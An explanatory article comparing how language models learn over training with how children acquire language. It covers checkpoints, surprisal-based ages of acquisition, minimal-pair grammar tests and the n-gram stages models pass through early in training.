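# How Language Models Learn over Training, Compared with How Children Acquire Language

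## What is compared when a model's training is set beside a child's learning?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words, or pieces of words, from the text around them. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start at random values, and training then adjusts them in anywhere from a few thousand to more than a million small updates. Researchers can test copies of the network saved at different points in training to get a learning curve, and compare it with the curves that developmental psychologists have drawn for children over several decades. They want to know which words and grammatical patterns come first, how much language each learner needs to acquire them, and what mistakes each makes along the way.

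### Next-word prediction and surprisal

Most current language models learn from a single task, in which the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and". If the next word is "sugar", a good model will have given it a high probability.

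The usual measure of success is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

If the model gave "sugar" a probability of 1/2, the surprisal would be 1 bit. At a probability of 1/8 it would be 3 bits, and at 1/1,024 it would be 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so lower surprisal means the model predicted the word better. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give "sugar" a surprisal of about 15.6 bits.

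The loss is the average surprisal over many tokens, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Trott points out that the overall loss curve would not show whether a model learns parts of speech, basic constructions and similarities of meaning together or one after another. Studies of learning therefore track the model's probabilities for particular words or sentences.

### Training steps and checkpoints

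In one training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program updates the weights once. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved after some number of steps. It is a complete working model, so researchers can test it the same way they test the finished one.

For years few outsiders could study a model at many points in its training, because developers published only the final weights or a handful of earlier copies. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released models for this purpose in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of it without near-duplicates. All the models trained on the same version were given the same text in the same order. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes. The runs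 at each size differ only in their random seed, so researchers can check whether a pattern is general or an accident of one run.

The other main source is the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, which began with *OLMo* (2024). With the latest generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released all intermediate checkpoints and the training text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses models from both families and two from a third project, LLM360.

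| Models | Public checkpoints | Text per step | Text in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 up to 143,000 | 2.1 million tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo (2024) | more than 500, every 1,000 steps | about 4.2 million tokens (1B model) | 3.1 trillion tokens (1B model) |
| OLMo 2 7B | from step 150, then mostly every 1,000 up to 928,646 | about 4.2 million tokens | 3.9 trillion tokens (main stage) |
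| OLMo 2 1B, early-training run | every 1,000 steps up to 37,000 | about 2.1 million tokens | about 78 billion tokens |

Pythia's dense early checkpoints matter because models change so much at the start of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tests Pythia at 27 points, 11 of them before step 1,000. OLMo 2 has far fewer early checkpoints. The first public one for its 7-billion-weight model comes after a billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). The developers later reran the beginning of a smaller model's training to fill part of the gap. According to Allen AI's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the rerun starts from the same weights but does not match the original exactly, because training at this scale is not fully deterministic.

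Steps are also a poor unit for comparing one model with another, and tokens are safer. Calculated from the step and token counts in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), OLMo 2 7B trains on about twice as much text per step as Pythia, so the two models have seen different amounts of text by step 1,000.

### The designs of the networks

The architecture of a model is the design of the network, and the main difference between designs lies in how they handle earlier words.

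A transformer uses a mechanism called attention. At each position, it compares the current token with earlier ones and draws information from the relevant ones, however far back they are in its context window. Pythia, the main OLMo models and the GPT series are all transformers.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Learned gates control what it keeps, adds and passes on. LSTMs were the standard language models until transformers replaced them in the late 2010s, and many older results in this field come from them.

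Mamba, a state-space model, also compresses the preceding tokens into a state of fixed size. Its rules for updating that state depend on the current token, and its mathematical form makes training on long sequences efficient.

RWKV is a modern recurrent network, so it carries a running state from token to token, like an LSTM. Its design lets training process many positions of a text in parallel, as with a transformer.

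*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) explains that attention accurately retrieves particular earlier items, while recurrent layers track a changing state. Many recent models combine the two. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), one such model, Nemotron 3 Nano, uses a version of Mamba in 85% of its layers and attention in the other 15%.

Checkpoints were available only for transformers until Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) published *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained Pythia-style transformers, Mamba and RWKV on identical sequences of text and released 73 checkpoints for each run. The runs are short, with 4,000 steps covering 2.1 billion tokens, as many as Pythia processes in its first 1,000 steps.

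Models also differ in which word they predict. GPT-style models predict the next word from the words before it. BERT, a transformer from 2018, learned to fill in words hidden within a sentence, so it could use the context on both sides. In "I like my ___ with cream and sugar", for example, it could use "with cream and sugar" to predict the missing word. A listener is in the same position as a GPT-style model, since speech arrives in order. The two kinds of model base their probabilities on different context, and a study that compares those probabilities has to allow for this.

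### What researchers know about children, and how

The largest body of evidence comes from parents. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) are checklists of words and early communicative behaviour. *Vocabulary Learning in Children from 8 to 30* describes two forms. The form for ages 8 to 16 months has 396 items and covers both what the child understands and what the child says. The form for 16 to 30 months has 680 items and covers the words the child says and early grammar. Marchman (2023) explains in *Parent report of early child language* that the forms are designed so that parents recognize words on a list, which is easier than recalling them, and report only on the present. Researchers have adapted the forms to more than 100 languages and dialects.

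*Wordbank* (Frank, Braginsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a public database of these reports, which held over 100,000 completed forms by February 2024 (Wordbank, *New languages!*, 2024). For each word, the database gives a curve showing the share of children who know it at each age. A common summary of the curve is the age at which half of children know the word.

Frank and colleagues acknowledge that some parents overestimate what their children know and others underestimate it, and that parents' reports of what young children understand are probably less accurate for function words such as "the" than for content words. The checklist also contains only a sample of the language's words, so it substantially understates the vocabulary of older children.

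Transcripts don't depend on the parent's judgement. CHILDES, the standard archive, contains recordings and transcripts of conversations with children from infancy to age six in 47 languages, and MacWhinney (2025) counts its many corpora that follow the same children over years among its great strengths. Transcripts show how children use words in sentences, including their errors, which a checklist can barely capture. But a child may still know a word that doesn't appear in an hour of talk, and transcription is so expensive that most studies have either a lot of speech from a few children or a little from many. CHILDES also includes what the adults said, so it provides training text for models as well as evidence about children.

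Experiments can measure what children who hardly speak understand, which neither of the other two sources captures well. In a typical study, the child hears a word and sees pictures while a camera records how quickly the child looks at the matching picture. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* pools 26 such datasets from over 2,500 children.

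None of these measures has an exact counterpart in a model. Surprisal measures how well a model predicts a word in running text, while whether a parent ticks "says" for a word also depends on whether the child can pronounce it and wants to say it. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) acknowledges that this limits his own comparison, because CDI scores partly reflect general changes in how well children produce speech.

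The broad course of children's language development is well established, though individual children reach each stage at quite different ages. Infants' eye movements show the first signs of word recognition at about 6 months, and children usually say their first words around their first birthday, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Word Learning*. Those words tend to be names for caregivers and common objects, greetings and bits of routine, such as "mama", "bottle", "bye-bye" and "peekaboo". Vocabulary grows slowly at first, then typically speeds up after about 50 words, often near the middle of the second year (I-LABS's *Vocabulary Growth* calls this the vocabulary spurt). Children then start to form short word combinations, at first often without the endings that mark tense. Their sentences lengthen between 24 and 30 months, and over the preschool years they add questions,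 subordinate clauses and other complex structures.

### How the two learners differ

The most obvious difference is the amount of language. Frank puts children's input at 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with 30 to 40 million as a rough upper bound by age three. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) put it at under 100 million words by age 13 in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Even though a token is on average a little shorter than a word, that is more than forty thousand times the language a child receives by age 13.

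A single Pythia training step covers roughly as many words as a child hears in two to sixteen months, depending on the household. Pythia processes the 100 million words of a childhood in about the first 64 of its 143,000 steps. Yet when Trott compared Pythia runs with different seeds on pairs such as "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him", the runs' preferences showed little or no agreement until they had processed half a billion to a billion tokens. A network that has received as much input as a fluent thirteen-year-old has therefore learned almost nothing. Researchers can compare the order in which abilities appear and disregard the amount of input, or they can train small models on small collections of text.

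Another difference is that models trained on small collections usually go over the same text many times. Frank trained GPT-2 models, a transformer design from 2019, in repeated passes over 24 million words of child-directed speech from CHILDES. Children do not hear everything said to them over again. They may replay some experiences in memory, which is one reason Warstadt and colleagues allowed repetition. But Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, judge hundreds of exposures to every sentence implausible, and they normally allow no more than ten. The largest models are closer to children in this one respect, since OLMo 2 went through its main training text about once.

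Models and children also learn from different kinds of material. Models train mostly on text written to be read, which uses passives more often than speech does and "I" and "you" less often. A child hears "ball" while someone rolls one across the floor, and gets an answer when she says the word herself. Children's experiences also differ, so there is no single standard childhood to compare with a model's training. Warstadt and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of speech directed at children varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups.

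Finally, a child's brain and body grow while the child is learning language. Memory, learning and processing speed all change substantially in the first three years, as Frank notes, and models have no equivalent maturation. A standard network has the same number of weights at the end of training as at the start. Developers usually shrink the size of the updates on a fixed schedule, but that is a setting of the training program, not growth. Children gain experience as their brains mature, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement, a problem that does not arise with models.

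### Why the path matters as well as the result

Two learners can reach the same competence by different routes. A finished model and an adult may both prefer "The keys to the cabinet are here" to "The keys to the cabinet is here". A learner could get this right by finding the subject and making the verb agree with it, or by storing which words tend to occur together. A test built from familiar words may not distinguish these methods, but the learning curves might. Stored combinations should work early for frequent words and late for rare ones, while a general rule, once learned, should help with many words at about the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that changes across training checkpoints can help to decide between rival explanations of what a model does.

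In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining a behaviour requires asking why it developed. One finding they cite is that smooth overall loss curves hide abrupt gains in particular skills, which become visible only when researchers split the loss by type of example.

The order of events does not by itself establish causes, but researchers can intervene on a model to test for them. Trott and a colleague studied how Pythia models come to distinguish the senses of a word like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, certain attention components began to attend to the disambiguating word at the point in training when performance improved. Disabling those components reduced performance but did not eliminate the ability. Disabling them at early checkpoints had no effect, because the model had not yet developed the ability.

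Researchers can also repeat part of a model's training with different text. Pythia's developers repeated the last 7% or 21% of training for some models, with most masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones, and a measure of gender bias fell. Nobody can return a child to an earlier age and change what the child heard, so claims about what causes children's learning rest much more on observation and short experiments.

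## How is a learning curve measured, and how much depends on the measure?

Testing every checkpoint of a model gives a series of scores for each word or rule. To say that the model learned one before another, a researcher has to decide from each series when in training the word or rule was learned. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can reverse the order in which skills appear, or make the same learning look sudden in one study and gradual in another.

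### From surprisal to an age of acquisition

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen developed a method for measuring when a model learns a single word, which later studies have built on. They trained two LSTMs and two transformers. One model of each type predicted words from the preceding text only, and the other also used the following text. They then estimated when the models learned each of 611 words from the CDI, the parents' checklist, excluding the few words that the models split into several tokens.

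To measure how models learned a word such as "eat", Chang and Bergen found up to 512 occurrences of it in text that the models had not trained on. At each of about 200 checkpoints, they averaged the model's surprisal over these occurrences. The word's learning curve plots these averages against training steps, and it generally falls as the model improves. The raw curve is bumpy, so they fitted a sigmoid to it, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from one level to another.

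The age of acquisition is the step at which the sigmoid crosses a cutoff. The cutoff lies halfway between the surprisal of a model that guesses at random and the lowest surprisal that this particular model ever reached for this particular word. The vocabulary had about 30,000 tokens, so random guessing gives log₂ 30,000, or about 14.9 bits. If the best value for "eat" is 4.9 bits, then:

cutoff = (14.9 + 4.9) / 2 = 9.9 bits

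If the fitted curve falls to 9.9 bits at step 2,000, the word's age of acquisition is 2,000 steps. Chang and Bergen express this as a base-10 logarithm, which is 3.3 here.

A cutoff halfway between two surprisals in bits is not halfway between the corresponding probabilities. A surprisal of 4.9 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 30, and 9.9 bits to about 1 in 950. The model in the example therefore counts as having learned "eat" when it typically gives the word a probability of about 1 in 950 at places where "eat" does come next. The cutoff also differs from word to word. If the model never gets below 10.9 bits for some rarer word, the cutoff for that word is 12.9 bits, or about 1 in 7,600.

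Chang and Bergen considered using the midpoint of the sigmoid instead, which doesn't require a chance level. It failed on words whose curves cover only part of an S. For "for", the best-fitting sigmoid started from a surprisal of more than 150,000 bits, and its midpoint fell at a tiny fraction of the first training step. They also tried cutoffs other than 50%, in increments of ten percentage points. The factors that predicted early or late learning kept the same direction in nearly every case, which suggests that these general effects don't depend much on the cutoff, though the order of any two words still might. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports both the age at 50% and an average over ten cutoffs from 50% to 95%.

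Words can also be ranked by how well the finished model predicts them, which takes much less work than evaluating checkpoints throughout training. This ranking correlates strongly with age of acquisition (0.88 to 0.92), but mostly because frequent words are both learned early and predicted well. After Chang and Bergen accounted for frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

The 50% cutoff imitates the usual criterion for children, the age at which half of them say the word. However, the model's curve tracks one learner's improvement, while the children's curve shows how many children say the word, according to their parents. A steep children's curve for "ball" means that most children start saying it at about the same age, but each child may have learned it quickly or slowly. A closer parallel would be to train many models and find the step at which half of them pass a fixed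 test for the word.

### What surprisal leaves out

Average surprisal is computed only where a word occurs, so a model that gave "dog" a high probability everywhere would score well on "dog". Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore compared nine measures. Some use contexts where the word belongs, some use contexts where it doesn't, and some use both. The measures also differ in their standard of comparison. Three of them score the model by how far its probabilities are from those of a much larger model.

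Some of the resulting curves do not move steadily in one direction, so a cutoff would give a poor estimate of when a word was learned. Ficarra and colleagues instead counted a word as learned once its curve changed little from one checkpoint to the next. This measures when learning ends, whereas Chang and Bergen measured when it is half done. Under Ficarra and colleagues' criterion, a word can count as learned even if its curve settles at a poor value.

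Most pairs of measures gave ages of acquisition that were weakly or negatively correlated. In models trained on the largest of three text collections, word frequency alone explained 61% of the variation in age under ordinary surprisal, but about 1% under one of the alternatives. None of the nine measures closely matched the order in which children learn words. A finding that models learn words in a certain order therefore applies only to the measure used until someone has checked it on others.

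### Minimal pairs, and two ways to date a skill

Grammar needs another kind of test, because a sentence's probability depends on its length, words and meaning as well as its grammar. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one point, such as "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie" (*Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, 2025). The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing gives 50%.

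The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, released in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 areas of English grammar such as agreement and question formation. A program generated the sentences by filling templates with words. Zorro, released in 2021, is built the same way but has 23 simpler sets and uses vocabulary typical of speech to children.

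The human standard for BLiMP is less solid than the size of the test suggests. It comes from 20 paid adults who each judged five pairs per set (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*). Individually, they agreed with the benchmark on roughly 90% of pairs, and their pooled answers agreed on 96%.

A researcher can date when a model learns a grammatical skill by finding the first checkpoint that reaches either a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, or a set share of the model's own best accuracy. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Emmy Liu and colleagues tried both measures on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or translating a word. Different models learned the tasks in a similar order when the threshold was a fixed 50% or 80%, with average rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.79. When the threshold was 50%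 or 80% of each model's own best accuracy, the average correlations fell to 0.53 and 0.50, and the orders for some pairs of models were barely correlated.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a large and a small model have these accuracies, in per cent, on plurals and on translation:

| Text processed (billion tokens) | Large: plurals | Large: translation | Small: plurals | Small: translation |
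|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 55 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| 80 | 85 | 55 | 58 | 35 |
| 160 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

With a fixed threshold of 50%, plurals come first in both models. Both reach the threshold for plurals at 20 billion tokens. The large model reaches it for translation at 40 billion, and the small model never does.

If the threshold is instead 80% of each model's best score on each task, the large model must reach 80% on plurals, where its best is 100%, and this takes until 80 billion tokens. It needs only 48% on translation, which it has by 40 billion, so translation now comes first. The small model still learns plurals first, at 20 billion tokens, and translation at 80 billion. The two models therefore learn the tasks in opposite orders under this criterion, although their order was the same under the previous one.

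Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold marks the point at which a model can do the task, whereas a weak model can reach most of its own low maximum score without being able to do much. That is plausible, but the stability could also arise because some tasks are hard for every model. Performance on such a task will rise slowly and level off low in every model, so a fixed threshold will put the task last even if learning began early.

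Relative thresholds have a further problem with minimal pairs, where guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 60%, a threshold of 80% of its best is 48%, which an untrained model passes by guessing. The threshold must instead be a share of the improvement over chance. Chang and Bergen's cutoff for words is measured from random guessing in this way, but it is still relative to the model's own best.

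### When a jump is real

Accuracy measures whether a model passes each pair, not by how much, so it can make steady change look like a jump. Suppose the model's average preference for the grammatical sentence, measured as the difference in surprisal, rises by half a bit at each checkpoint: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1. If nearly all the pairs lie within half a bit of the average, accuracy will be about 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The preference rises at a constant rate, but the accuracy curve is flat, then rises sharply, then is flat again. Pairs made from one template are so alike that the model may well start passing them all at about the same time.

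Tests that require an exact answer several tokens long exaggerate even more. If the model gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. This rises to 17% at 0.7 and 59% at 0.9. A skill with long answers therefore tends to pass a fixed threshold later than one with short answers, even if the model's accuracy per token is the same for both.

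In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reports of sudden new abilities in larger models arose this way. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the jumps became smooth curves when they replotted the results with continuous measures. Later work has shown that some jumps remain on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and found the same turning point in accuracy, in the probability of the correct answer and in a continuous error score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models from many random seeds and found that they still fell into separate clusters on a continuous measure. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some sudden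 changes but not all. A jump in accuracy is therefore a reason to check the underlying probabilities before drawing any conclusion.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, avoid accuracy altogether. They wanted to know when a model starts to treat verbs of giving differently from verbs of motion. Each kind can come before "to the", but "gave free burritos to the" leads to a recipient, such as "public", and "goes to the" leads to a place, such as "airport". At each checkpoint they collected the model's probabilities for every possible next token after each kind of verb. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, A and B:

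D(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M)

M is the average of A and B. KL(A‖M) is the average extra surprisal from predicting words with M when they are actually drawn from A. The divergence is zero if A and B are identical and 1 bit if they have no tokens in common. It has no pass/fail threshold, so the curve changes gradually when the probabilities do, and a rise from near zero shows that the model has begun to distinguish the two contexts.

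This measure doesn't show that the model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence correctly, or for the right reason. In another of Jian and Manning's experiments, on relative clauses, two kinds of sentence separated at the very start of training because the word "thinks" appeared in every sentence of one kind and none of the other. The effect shrank when they varied the verb. They also still needed a threshold to date the rise, which they set at 0.01 above the average of the first 30 steps.

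### The time axis and the shape of the curve

Models change so much early on that researchers usually plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from step 100 to step 1,000 is the same as from 100,000 to 1,000,000. A logarithmic axis keeps events in the same order but can greatly change a curve's shape.

Suppose that after s steps a model has made s / (s + 1,000) of its eventual progress. It is halfway at step 1,000, 91% of the way at step 10,000 and 99% at step 100,000. Plotted on a linear axis, its learning is fastest at the start and then slows down. On a logarithmic axis, the same progress forms an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow end. The slow start appears only because the logarithmic axis stretches out the first hundred steps. Studies of children plot age in months on a linear axis, so an S-shaped curve for a child and one for a model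 on a logarithmic axis may describe different courses of learning.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß studied the shapes of learning curves directly in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (CLASP 2024). They followed all 67 BLiMP sets through the training of ten models and sorted the curves by eye, with the help of fitted polynomials. Four of the models were small Llama-style transformers that they trained themselves on 10 or 100 million tokens. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion weights.

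| Shape of the accuracy curve | Small Llama models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast early gain, then level | 33% | 46% |
| Slow start, rapid rise, then level | 12% | 13% |
| Dip, then recovery | 12% | 4% |
| Level throughout | 15% | 15% |
| Lasting decline, or never settles | 27% | 22% |

The average score for an area of grammar often looked orderly when the scores for its parts did not. In subject-verb agreement, some test sets improved while others got worse, and some of their curves were near mirror images. We would expect this from a model learning to match the verb to the nearest noun. It would improve on "The keys are here" and get worse on "The keys to the cabinet are here", and the average would barely change.

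Each of these models was trained only once, so some of the erratic curves could be due to chance. However, Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite a 2022 study of two other transformers in which some sets also declined, and did so again when training was repeated from different random starting weights. The spacing of the checkpoints is a bigger concern. Half of them fall in the first tenth of training, where Pythia has about one for every 3 billion tokens. A slow start that lasted less than a billion tokens would hardly show, and the curve would look like fast early gain. This may partly explain why none of the larger Pythia models' curves were S-shaped, while nearly half of the smallest model's were.

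### Do the tests measure what they name?

One BLiMP set, meant to test the rules for reflexive pronouns, always pairs a grammatical sentence containing a word like "her" with an ungrammatical one containing a word like "herself". Bunzeck and Zarrieß point out that "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself" in a large collection of web text. A model that used only word frequencies would pass, and accuracy on this set is almost perfect from the earliest checkpoints.

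*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) had already made this objection to template-made tests in general. All the pairs in a set share one structure, so a model can use any accidental regularity in the template to find the answer. In BLiMP's agreement sets, for instance, the subject is always the first noun, so "agree with the first noun" works as well as the real rule. One Zorro set can be solved by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is *the*. Simple rules of this kind, which refer only to particular words and their positions, scored 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP.

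The researchers also tried two 5-gram models, one using words and the other parts of speech. A 5-gram model estimates the probability of each word from counts of what followed the previous four. They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same 5 million words of speech to children. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and on about a third of BLiMP's. The templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", and the researchers doubt that the oddness always affects both members of a pair equally.

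A high score doesn't prove knowledge of grammar, but the objection doesn't prove that models use the shortcuts either. The authors wrote their rules knowing the answers, and they do not claim that models follow them. BabyBERTa still averaged 79% on Zorro, against 63% for the word-based 5-gram model. On BLiMP's two agreement sets with a distracting noun between subject and verb, a 5-gram model trained on 3 billion words of news scored far below chance, while neural models did much better. Unlike the four sets without a distractor, these two can show that a model has learned something beyond short sequences of words. Researchers can therefore run the simple baselines first and give weight only to the sets on which the baselines fail.

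Better test sentences also help. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger collection, for which linguists wrote eight plausible sentences for each of 519 sentence types and many people rated them. On this collection, a 3-gram model with a correction for sentence length and word frequency did about as well as BabyBERTa, but the comparison was uneven because the 3-gram model had trained on 100 million words. Among newer benchmarks, *BLiMPPI* (2026) uses naturalistic sentences in several languages to test words like "any" and "ever", and *BLiMP-RO* (2026) has hand-written pairs of Romanian sentences, each judged by at least 50 native speakers.

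Language models are a poor substitute for human judges when checking minimal pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that models flagged few of the pairs that people rejected. The pairs the models did flag tended to be ones that language models get wrong, so removing those pairs raises the models' scores.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that English-speaking children learn basic word order and the main inflections before the age of three, from a fraction of the 100 million words often used to train models on a child-sized amount of text, and learn passives considerably later. A model that gets all of these right after 100 million words may have learned them in any order, so even a sound test doesn't show the order if it is given only at that point. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to plot a model's accuracy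 on each construction against the amount of text it has processed, and to compare the result with the age at which children master that construction.

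## What does a language model rely on at each stage of training?

A model can pass some grammar tests, such as those in BLiMP that contrast "her" with "herself", by favouring the sentence with the more frequent words. To find out whether models predict this way, researchers compare a model's probabilities at each checkpoint with those of simpler predictors that use only counts of words and short sequences. Early in training, the probabilities match very closely. Models first predict words largely by their overall frequency, then by the word just before, and then by progressively longer stretches of the preceding text.

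### What an n-gram predictor would guess

An n-gram probability is the share of times that a word followed the previous n−1 words in some collection of text:

P(word | previous n−1 words) = count(previous n−1 words, then the word) / count(previous n−1 words)

Take the sentence "The night nurse got home at dawn and went to bed in the ___", where the next word is "morning". With invented but plausible counts from a billion words of text, three predictors might do as follows:

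| Predictor | Context it uses | Top guess | Probability of "morning" | Surprisal of "morning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | "the" (5%) | 0.02% | 12.3 bits |
| Bigram | "the" | "first" (1%) | 0.2% | 9.0 bits |
| 5-gram | "to bed in the" | "evening" (25%) | 20% | 2.3 bits |

The unigram predictor predicts "the" everywhere, even straight after another "the". The bigram predictor avoids that mistake, but it uses only the previous word, which is too little to show what the sentence is about. The 5-gram predictor predicts a time of day, but "night nurse" and "dawn" lie outside its window, so it ranks the usual bedtime first. A predictor that used the whole sentence would rank "morning" first.

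Most five-word sequences are rare, and many good ones never occur even in a huge collection of text. When a sequence has a count of zero, Michaelov and colleagues, whose study of training stages is the broadest so far, drop the earliest word of the context and multiply the shorter sequence's estimate by 0.4. They repeat this until they reach a sequence that does occur or only the word's own frequency is left. A 5-gram estimate for an unusual phrase can therefore be little more than a bigram or unigram estimate.

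### From word frequency to longer contexts

Chang and Bergen noticed the first two stages in 2021, in the learning curves they used to calculate ages of acquisition. Many curves began at the surprisal of random guessing and then moved towards that of a unigram predictor, even when this made the prediction worse. For example, "lollipop" is so rare that a unigram predictor gives it a lower probability than random guessing among 30,000 tokens would, and the LSTM's surprisal for the word rose towards the unigram value before it fell.

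They then used KL divergence to compare each model's predictions with unigram and bigram predictions over 16,000 sequences. All four models, both LSTMs and transformers, first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while still approaching the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too. A bigram stage is unsurprising in an LSTM, which reads tokens one after another. It is more surprising in the transformers, which had no such built-in bias toward the neighbouring word because they had not yet learned what their position markers meant at the start of training.

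Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the sequence to 5-grams. They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each, from different starting weights and with the text in different orders, and followed the surprisal of a million individual tokens across 222 checkpoints. The models were most similar to a unigram predictor at around step 1,000. Their similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictors then peaked in that order. The text that the models produced at each point changed accordingly:

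| Step | Tokens processed | Typical continuation of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 million | Almost nothing but "the", commas and full stops |
| 1,000 | 33 million | Short, frequent phrases over and over; 86.5% of continuations contain "of the first" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | Mostly coherent sentences, but 10.8% repeat a three-word phrase at least three times |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | Closer to the topic of the prompt; 6.0% have such repetition |
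| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | Coherent text over several sentences; 4.7% have such repetition |

By step 1,000, these models had processed about as much language as a three-year-old has heard by Frank's upper estimate, but they were still producing fragments like "of the first".

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia on artificial text generated from n-gram counts in its training text. In the unigram text, each token is drawn at random, weighted by its frequency. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that relied on bigrams alone would predict the bigram text as well as possible, while a model that also used grammar and topic to predict the next token would do worse.

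Pythia's loss on both the unigram and the bigram text fell steeply, reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, and then rose until about step 1,000. It reached the low point earlier for the unigram text. While the loss on these texts rose, the models were improving on real English, which shares only its short-range statistics with them. The random seed made very little difference to these curves.

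After about step 1,000, the loss on the artificial text fell again, especially in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues think this is because the models had begun to pick up the text's odd statistics from the earlier part of each passage. Late checkpoints of the largest Pythia model did predict better further into a passage, whereas early checkpoints predicted equally well throughout.

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports the opposite order. The study trained transformers on an artificial grammar and examined how their internal representations changed. The models learned the most abstract, global patterns first and more local dependencies later, and they overgeneralized from the start. These results may be compatible with the n-gram stages. A network could sort words into broad classes internally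 while its output still followed word frequency, and an artificial grammar may lack much of what makes short sequences so informative in English.

### Forgetting, and agreement between runs

Chang and colleagues found that the surprisal of individual tokens often jumps up as well as down during training. They measured forgetting by fitting a smooth curve to each token's surprisal and adding up the curve's rises. In one high-scoring example, the model has to predict "lane" after "fast" in a passage about an app tool called "fastlane".

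Tokens with a low 5-gram probability were the most likely to be forgotten. Word frequency explained 8% of the variation in forgetting, and 5-gram probability explained a further 15%. The n-gram stages may explain this. A model that predicts mostly from word frequency gives "lane" a small probability everywhere. As it starts to use the preceding words, it shifts probability to the usual continuations of "fast", and unusual continuations become less likely until the model can use the wider passage.

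Not all tokens recover after their surprisal rises. Among 269 tokens with high forgetting scores but very low final surprisal, 92% had recovered from a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits. Chang and colleagues also looked at 122 tokens with very low 5-gram probabilities and apparently very early ages of acquisition. Most of them reached their best surprisal within the first 1,000 steps and then got worse, and 96% never improved on random guessing by more than 5%. The half-way criterion had given early ages of acquisition to tokens that the model hardly learned. A rise in one token's surprisal doesn't necessarily mean that the model has got worse overall, since its new probabilities may fit that token worse but English as a whole better.

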